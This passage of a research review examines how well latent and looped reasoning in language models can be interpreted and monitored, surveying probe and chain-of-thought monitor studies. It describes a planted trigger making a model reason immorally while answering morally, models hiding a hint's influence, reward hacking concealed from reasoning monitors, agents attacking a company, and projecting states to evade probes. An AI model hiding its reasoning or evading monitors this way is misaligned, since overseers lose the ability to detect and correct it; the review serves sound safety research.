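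Appealing to backup circuits is a weak defence of the disabling test, since they would make its results harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording acknowledge a more serious limitation in their choice of games. They recorded only the games starting up, which uses many operations at once. They say that disabling transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The study is therefore strong evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis, but weaker evidence against experiments designed to distinguish between two hypotheses.

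### What artificial networks make possible

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are better than a computer chip for testing neuroscience methods. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and they learn their tasks. Researchers can also record every unit, so unrecorded inputs can't be the reason an explanation fails. They can change any connection and run the network again, so when an analysis suggests how a network works, they can test that explanation with an experiment the same day.

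Such tests have already changed views of some methods. Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to something must be important for processing it. In artificial networks, strongly selective units have turned out to matter much less than this assumption implies, and selectivity is sometimes associated with worse performance. Lindsay also describes work on recurrent networks in which similarity analysis picked up differences unrelated to what the networks computed, while some features of their dynamics reflected the computation more consistently.

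Jonas and Kording value the chip because they know the right answer in advance. Lindsay warns that someone who knows the answer may steer an analysis towards it and credit the method, and may build methods that find only the simple mechanisms people expect. Testing a method on both understood and unfamiliar networks works well. Researchers can use a network trained on parity, or one built to run a known algorithm, to measure how often the method misses a step that is there or finds one that isn't. They can then use a network that nobody understands to check whether the method leads to predictions that come true. The Sokoban researchers did this when they used their account to make the network solve larger puzzles.

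Researchers need good experiments even when they have complete access to a model. Aswal and colleagues could read and edit every number in their models, but they still needed a matched control to show that the search pattern didn't depend on feedback.

### Tests for an explanation

Suppose researchers claim that a model's third thought holds the first intermediate result and that the model uses it to reach the answer. The cases above suggest what they should check:

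1. **The readout does much worse on a control.** For a trained probe, the control can be random labels, or real labels shuffled among third thoughts. For the logit lens, it can be a model that never trained with thoughts. Without such a control, ordinary Llama would seem to have as good a scratchpad as CODI.
2. **The pattern weakens when the mechanism is missing.** Coconut's search pattern fails here, because a model with learned tokens and no feedback shows it too.
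3. **Replacing the result produces the specific answer it implies.** The replacement should be a state the model could reach by itself. Making part of a thought 100 times as large shows only that the answer can be pushed.
4. **Removal and replacement give compatible results.** In the Llama version of Coconut they didn't, and the mixed-stage model did better without thoughts, perhaps because it went back to writing.
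5. **The evidence doesn't rest on the size of the pattern.** Position accounted for 99.1% of the variance in one model's thoughts and had almost no effect on its answers.
6. **The explanation beats a named rival on a case where they disagree.** Two algorithms for XOR passed every intervention, and "needed for Donkey Kong" fitted the results for transistors that only add digits.
7. **The finding holds in another model.** CODI's regular alternation disappeared between GPT-2 and Llama, and so did the link between unchanging thoughts and unimportant ones.

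## How well can latent reasoning be monitored?

A signal can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't explain how the model reaches its answers. One of the main monitoring methods today is reading the chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that this works better in practical settings than monitoring only the model's actions, and that longer chains usually reveal more. Latent reasoning could weaken such monitors because it lets a model do more of its reasoning between one word and the next.

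### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning might expose misbehaviour. The first is that a model may tend to write out its plans even when it doesn't need to, although future training could override that habit. The second, stronger reason is that a model must write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks. An ordinary transformer can return a result to its first layer only as a token, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than one forward pass can hold must go through the text.

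If a task needs $S$ consecutive steps and one pass through the model provides $L$ of them, the number of tokens the model has to write before its answer is at least

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{S}{L} \right\rceil - 1$$

A model that does 100 steps per pass needs at least five tokens to complete a 600-step task. If the same model runs its layers four times for each token, it does 400 steps per pass and needs at least one. With continuous thoughts it needs none, because each thought carries the last layer's result directly back to the first layer.

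In practice, models write far more than this minimum, and nobody could read a plan from five tokens. The argument also depends on models using words in their usual senses. Korbak and colleagues think current models do, because these models learned to write from human text. Even then, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some harmful actions may need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious ones, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably do need planning, but they leave the question open.

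### Telling whether a model relied on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov measured how much worse monitoring gets when there is no written reasoning to read. They compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, reasoned in writing or used continuous thoughts. The continuous-thought models were CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI trained with a decoder that tries to recover one written step from each thought.

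The behaviour to detect was reliance on a hint. Each question came in two versions, one of which added a sentence where the user suggests the correct answer. If $\hat{y}_0$ is the model's answer without the hint and $\hat{y}_1$ its answer with the hint, the label is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \text{ and } \hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

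If a model answers 1,020 both with and without the hint, it didn't need the hint, so $Y$ is 0. If it answers 980 without the hint and 1,020 with it, $Y$ is 1. The monitor sees only the run with the hint. Ferreira and colleagues used correct hints because a model seldom arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself, so with wrong hints a monitor could detect reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

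The released arithmetic models used hints poorly. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user suggested the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all the models to exploit hints, which raised accuracy above 93% with a hint and hardly changed it without one. This made the models comparable, but hint use learned in ordinary training might be easier or harder to detect.

They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it. If three hint-reliant answers get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other answers get 0.6 and 0.2, the hint-reliant answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

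The table compares text monitors, which are language models trained to spot hint reliance, with probes on the hidden states at the answer tokens. The first number in each cell is for questions from the same collection as the training data and the second is for a different collection. (The first numbers follow from the reported scores on new data and the average change.)

| Model | What the monitor reads | Arithmetic | Everyday knowledge |
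|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| No reasoning | hidden states | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | reasoning and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | hidden states | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | answer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI | thoughts decoded with the logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | hidden states | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |

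The probe was the most consistent monitor. It scored about 0.9 on familiar arithmetic for every model, including the one that didn't reason.

Written reasoning helped the text monitor with arithmetic because when the model relied on a hint, its answer usually contradicted its working. The final answer differed from the last result in the working in 79% of hint-reliant answers, compared with 4% of other answers. The figures were 26% and 7% for questions about everyday knowledge, where a model can find plausible support for almost any option. When the researchers created more mismatches by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant answers with reasoning from another question, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

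On arithmetic, decoding CODI's thoughts closed most of the monitoring gap between latent and written reasoning. It didn't help on everyday knowledge questions, where the logit lens mostly returned unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder did no better, producing a step that began with "People" for every thought.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the access to a model's internals matter more than whether it reasons in text. The results on new data only partly support this. On new arithmetic problems, all the probes still performed well. On new everyday-knowledge questions, the probe's score fell by 0.05 or 0.06 for the models that reasoned in writing or not at all, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's probe ended at 0.53, below the 0.63 from checking whether the answer matches the hint. It isn't clear why, since earlier tests found that models hardly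 need their continuous thoughts for such questions.

The best probe also reads the hidden states at the answer, after the reasoning is over. That is early enough to stop an agent from acting, but not to interrupt the reasoning that led to the action.

### Recognising hard questions

A probe could also score well by recognising hard questions. Because the hint is always correct, under the definition of hint reliance $Y$ can equal 1 only if the model gets the question wrong without it. If the model always follows the hint, the hint-reliant cases are exactly the questions it can't answer alone. This may partly explain why monitors did so well on a model that writes no reasoning.

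Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this kind of explanation on a further-trained version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. His probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning to predict whether the model would solve a logic puzzle. It had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

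Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. But a language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so access to the hidden states gave little advantage here, even though the probed model was looped.

The timing of the test also mattered. In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The probe could therefore have been checking an answer instead of predicting one, in which case it would not have given developers an early warning.

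More encouragingly, another of Kirin's results suggests that a developer might not need a new monitor for every loop or round of training. A probe that ranked finished answers by quality worked on related versions of Ouro without retraining, and a probe trained on the last loop worked almost as well on the first loop as a probe trained on that loop. But these models all belong to one family, so they are probably more alike than models trained separately.

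### A planted behaviour

When a model relies on a hint, its answer usually shows it. In *Ulterior Motives*, Sharan Ramjee tested whether a probe could detect bad reasoning that doesn't show in the answer. Ramjee trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 on 10,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and trained it to respond to two artificial tokens. The first token was meant to make the model reason immorally in its thoughts while still choosing a moral action. Adding the second let the immoral reasoning affect the answer.

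| Tokens in the prompt | Intended reasoning | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| neither | moral | 94.2% |
| first only | immoral | 91.7% |
| second only | moral | 93.8% |
| both | immoral | 12.4% |

Someone who read only the answers could hardly tell the first two rows apart. Ramjee trained a probe on each of the six thoughts to separate the last two rows, where the behaviour differs visibly, then tested each probe on the first two. The test AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first thought to 0.651 at the sixth. He suggests that the model plans the immoral action early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on early thoughts.

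This is a promising design, because it uses cases where misbehaviour is obvious to find cases where it is hidden. But the probe may simply have detected a trace of the first token. In both the training pair and the test pair, the rows it has to separate differ in whether the prompt contains that token, and a trace of the token would also be strongest in the first thought and fade later. The design rules out this explanation only for the second token. A control with another artificial token that had no effect on behaviour would show how much of the 0.951 comes from immoral reasoning.

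The model is also tiny, and Ramjee notes that misaligned reasoning may look different when it arises without a planted trigger. Still, the study shows that a model's thoughts can contain a reliable sign of a state that its answers barely reveal.

### More loops and less disclosure

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, so a text monitor may work on it, but extra loops might let the model leave more of its reasoning out of the text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this by running the two Ouro Thinking models with four, six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the user suggests the correct answer, and in the other three, the prompt contains an extra condition that should affect the answer. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned using the suggestion or condition.

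Wang and colleagues score monitorability by comparing how often the judge flags a run with how often the information must have mattered. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the model's success rates without and with it, and $f$ the share of successful runs with it that the judge flags:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{f}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1},\ 1\right)$$

If a suggestion raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on it. A judge that flags 30% of the successes gets a score of 0.6. Unlike AUROC, this score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a judge that flagged every run would get a perfect 1.

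The researchers also ran stress tests, in which the prompt encourages the model to keep the information's influence out of its written reasoning. In one of these tests, extra loops made the smaller model much less monitorable on three tasks:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks changed little. In one logic problem, the model with four loops openly treated the user's suggestion as the target. With six loops it used the suggestion as a check, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the suggestion.

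With eight loops instead of four, the model's average success rate across the eight tasks in this stress test was nearly unchanged (67.2% versus 66.7%), and its responses were slightly longer, so the change in monitorability wasn't simply due to the model failing or writing less. Across 32 combinations of model, task and stress test, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in success rate (−0.13) or response length (0.25). With only 32 combinations, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest link is still possible.

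The extra loops might reduce the model's need to write about the suggestion, or they might make it better at following the instruction to leave it out. The declines appeared under the stress tests, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. Eight loops is twice as many as Ouro was trained with, and earlier work found that Ouro's accuracy on maths problems falls sharply at that depth. A model trained with eight loops from the beginning could behave differently. The logic task also had only 50 questions, and the scores counted only questions where the suggestion helped at every depth.

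Wang and colleagues then compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. In the same stress test, the looped model scored 78.8% on average, and the ordinary ones scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without the stress test, the looped model scored higher than all six. This is evidence against the idea that looping always makes models harder to monitor, but Nanbeige runs its layers only twice, and the models differ in their training data and in many other ways. Wang and colleagues also cite a forum post by Nick Kuhn and colleagues, who found that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

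### The dispute over Astra

The looped and continuous-thought models in these experiments had at most a few billion parameters. Latent reasoning became a commercial issue in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would make less of the model's reasoning visible. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

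The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*). If looping became normal, they said, other companies might extend it until their models' reasoning was completely opaque. The models that Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab announced in November also use latent reasoning, though the two companies weren't necessarily following OpenAI's example.

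Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means how much consecutive computation the model can do before it has to write a token. If this figure is right, Astra only partly weakens the argument made by Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, because the model would still have to write tokens during long tasks. Doubling $L$ roughly halves the minimum number of tokens for a long task. In the 600-step example, going from 100 steps per pass to 200 lowers the minimum from five tokens to two.

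But how much a model can do without writing doesn't depend only on the number of steps in a pass, because a better-trained model may do more in each step. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Neel Nanda and Rohan Subramani in which Astra solved complex reasoning problems with no chain of thought. They also note that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in Astra's monitorability compared with OpenAI's previous models. Evidently, a model can become much harder to monitor while staying within Pachocki's limit on depth.

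Pachocki also said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examined this with two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI has warned elsewhere that a model with such control could reshape or obscure its reasoning in response to signs that it is being monitored. The measures closely match Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for expecting useful text, since the first tests whether a model needs to write out its reasoning and the second tests whether it could write something else.

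The study found that models that predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture improve this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. These findings support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder anyway, but they also show that architecture contributes. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent. This conclusion is more credible because it is unwelcome to a company that relies on such monitoring.

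Others have since reported similar trends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that pretrained models with lower perplexity consistently go on to do more without a chain of thought. draganover asks all leading labs to publish this relationship for their own models. Such figures would be more useful than a ratio to GPT-4's depth, because they measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

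### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

As the text becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on hidden states, but a probe can find only what its builders taught it to find. Ferreira and colleagues labelled hint reliance by running every question twice, Ramjee planted the behaviour himself, and Kirin could check each answer. For an ordinary linear probe, the result of all this labelling is a single direction $w$ and a threshold $b$:

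$$p(\text{behaviour} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Suppose hint reliance moves a two-number state along $(1, 0)$, so the trained probe has $w = (1, 0)$. If the model later starts to sabotage its work, and this moves the state along $(0, 1)$, the probe's output won't change. A probe that scores 0.95 on hint reliance is therefore no evidence that the model isn't doing something else.

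Someone reading a model's written reasoning, by contrast, can notice a problem that nobody had listed or collected examples of. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn. Korbak and colleagues add that written reasoning has exposed flaws in tests, for example when a model recognised that it was in an evaluation.

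Methods that put hidden states into words come closest to replacing this, but their descriptions can contain false claims, so an investigator would have to confirm each finding another way. A monitor could also flag states unlike those seen in normal use. This requires no examples of misbehaviour, but new subjects and new users would cause false alarms, and a model could misbehave in states that look normal.

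Labelled examples are hardest to get for the behaviours that matter most, which are rare or have never happened. Developers can create examples artificially, as Ramjee did, but they then have to assume that the real behaviour looks the same inside the model. That assumption may be wrong, since scores fell on everyday-knowledge questions even though only the questions had changed.

When harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false even if it works as intended. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, it will catch 90 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms. An AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful actions are. Such a monitor could still be useful if false alarms are easy to handle. For example, Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer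 could have the model try again whenever a monitor flags an action.

### What happens when training rewards passing

Giving a model a lower reward whenever its monitor raises an alarm can train it to give up the behaviour or to hide it, because both earn the same reward.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while their frequency stayed about the same in a comparable run without this pressure. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for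 these terms would have recorded an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Probes are open to the same problem. A model can avoid a linear probe by removing the part of its state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe then gives the same output for every state, but in a model with 768-dimensional states, the other 767 dimensions are unaffected. If any of them also carry the information, the model can still use it. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which models evaded monitors of their hidden states in this general way. They chose a type of probe that weighs many tokens together partly because earlier work had found it more robust, but their own experiments don't test it on models under pressure to evade it.

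A monitor may become less reliable even if developers keep it out of training and use it only to observe. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix problems in one training run after another, they may gradually select for models whose problems it misses, even though no single model was trained against it.

Training could also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method of rewarding models for written reasoning that makes their own outputs easier to predict. The method uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular detector to evade. It improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. In models without this problem, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

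Bakker and Anwar's reward applies to written reasoning, which a continuous-thought model may not produce. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some continuous thoughts and training them directly to support monitoring. For example, one thought could be trained to indicate whether the model is relying on a hint. But this training would again require labelled cases, and the model could still use its other thoughts for the reasoning that needs monitoring.
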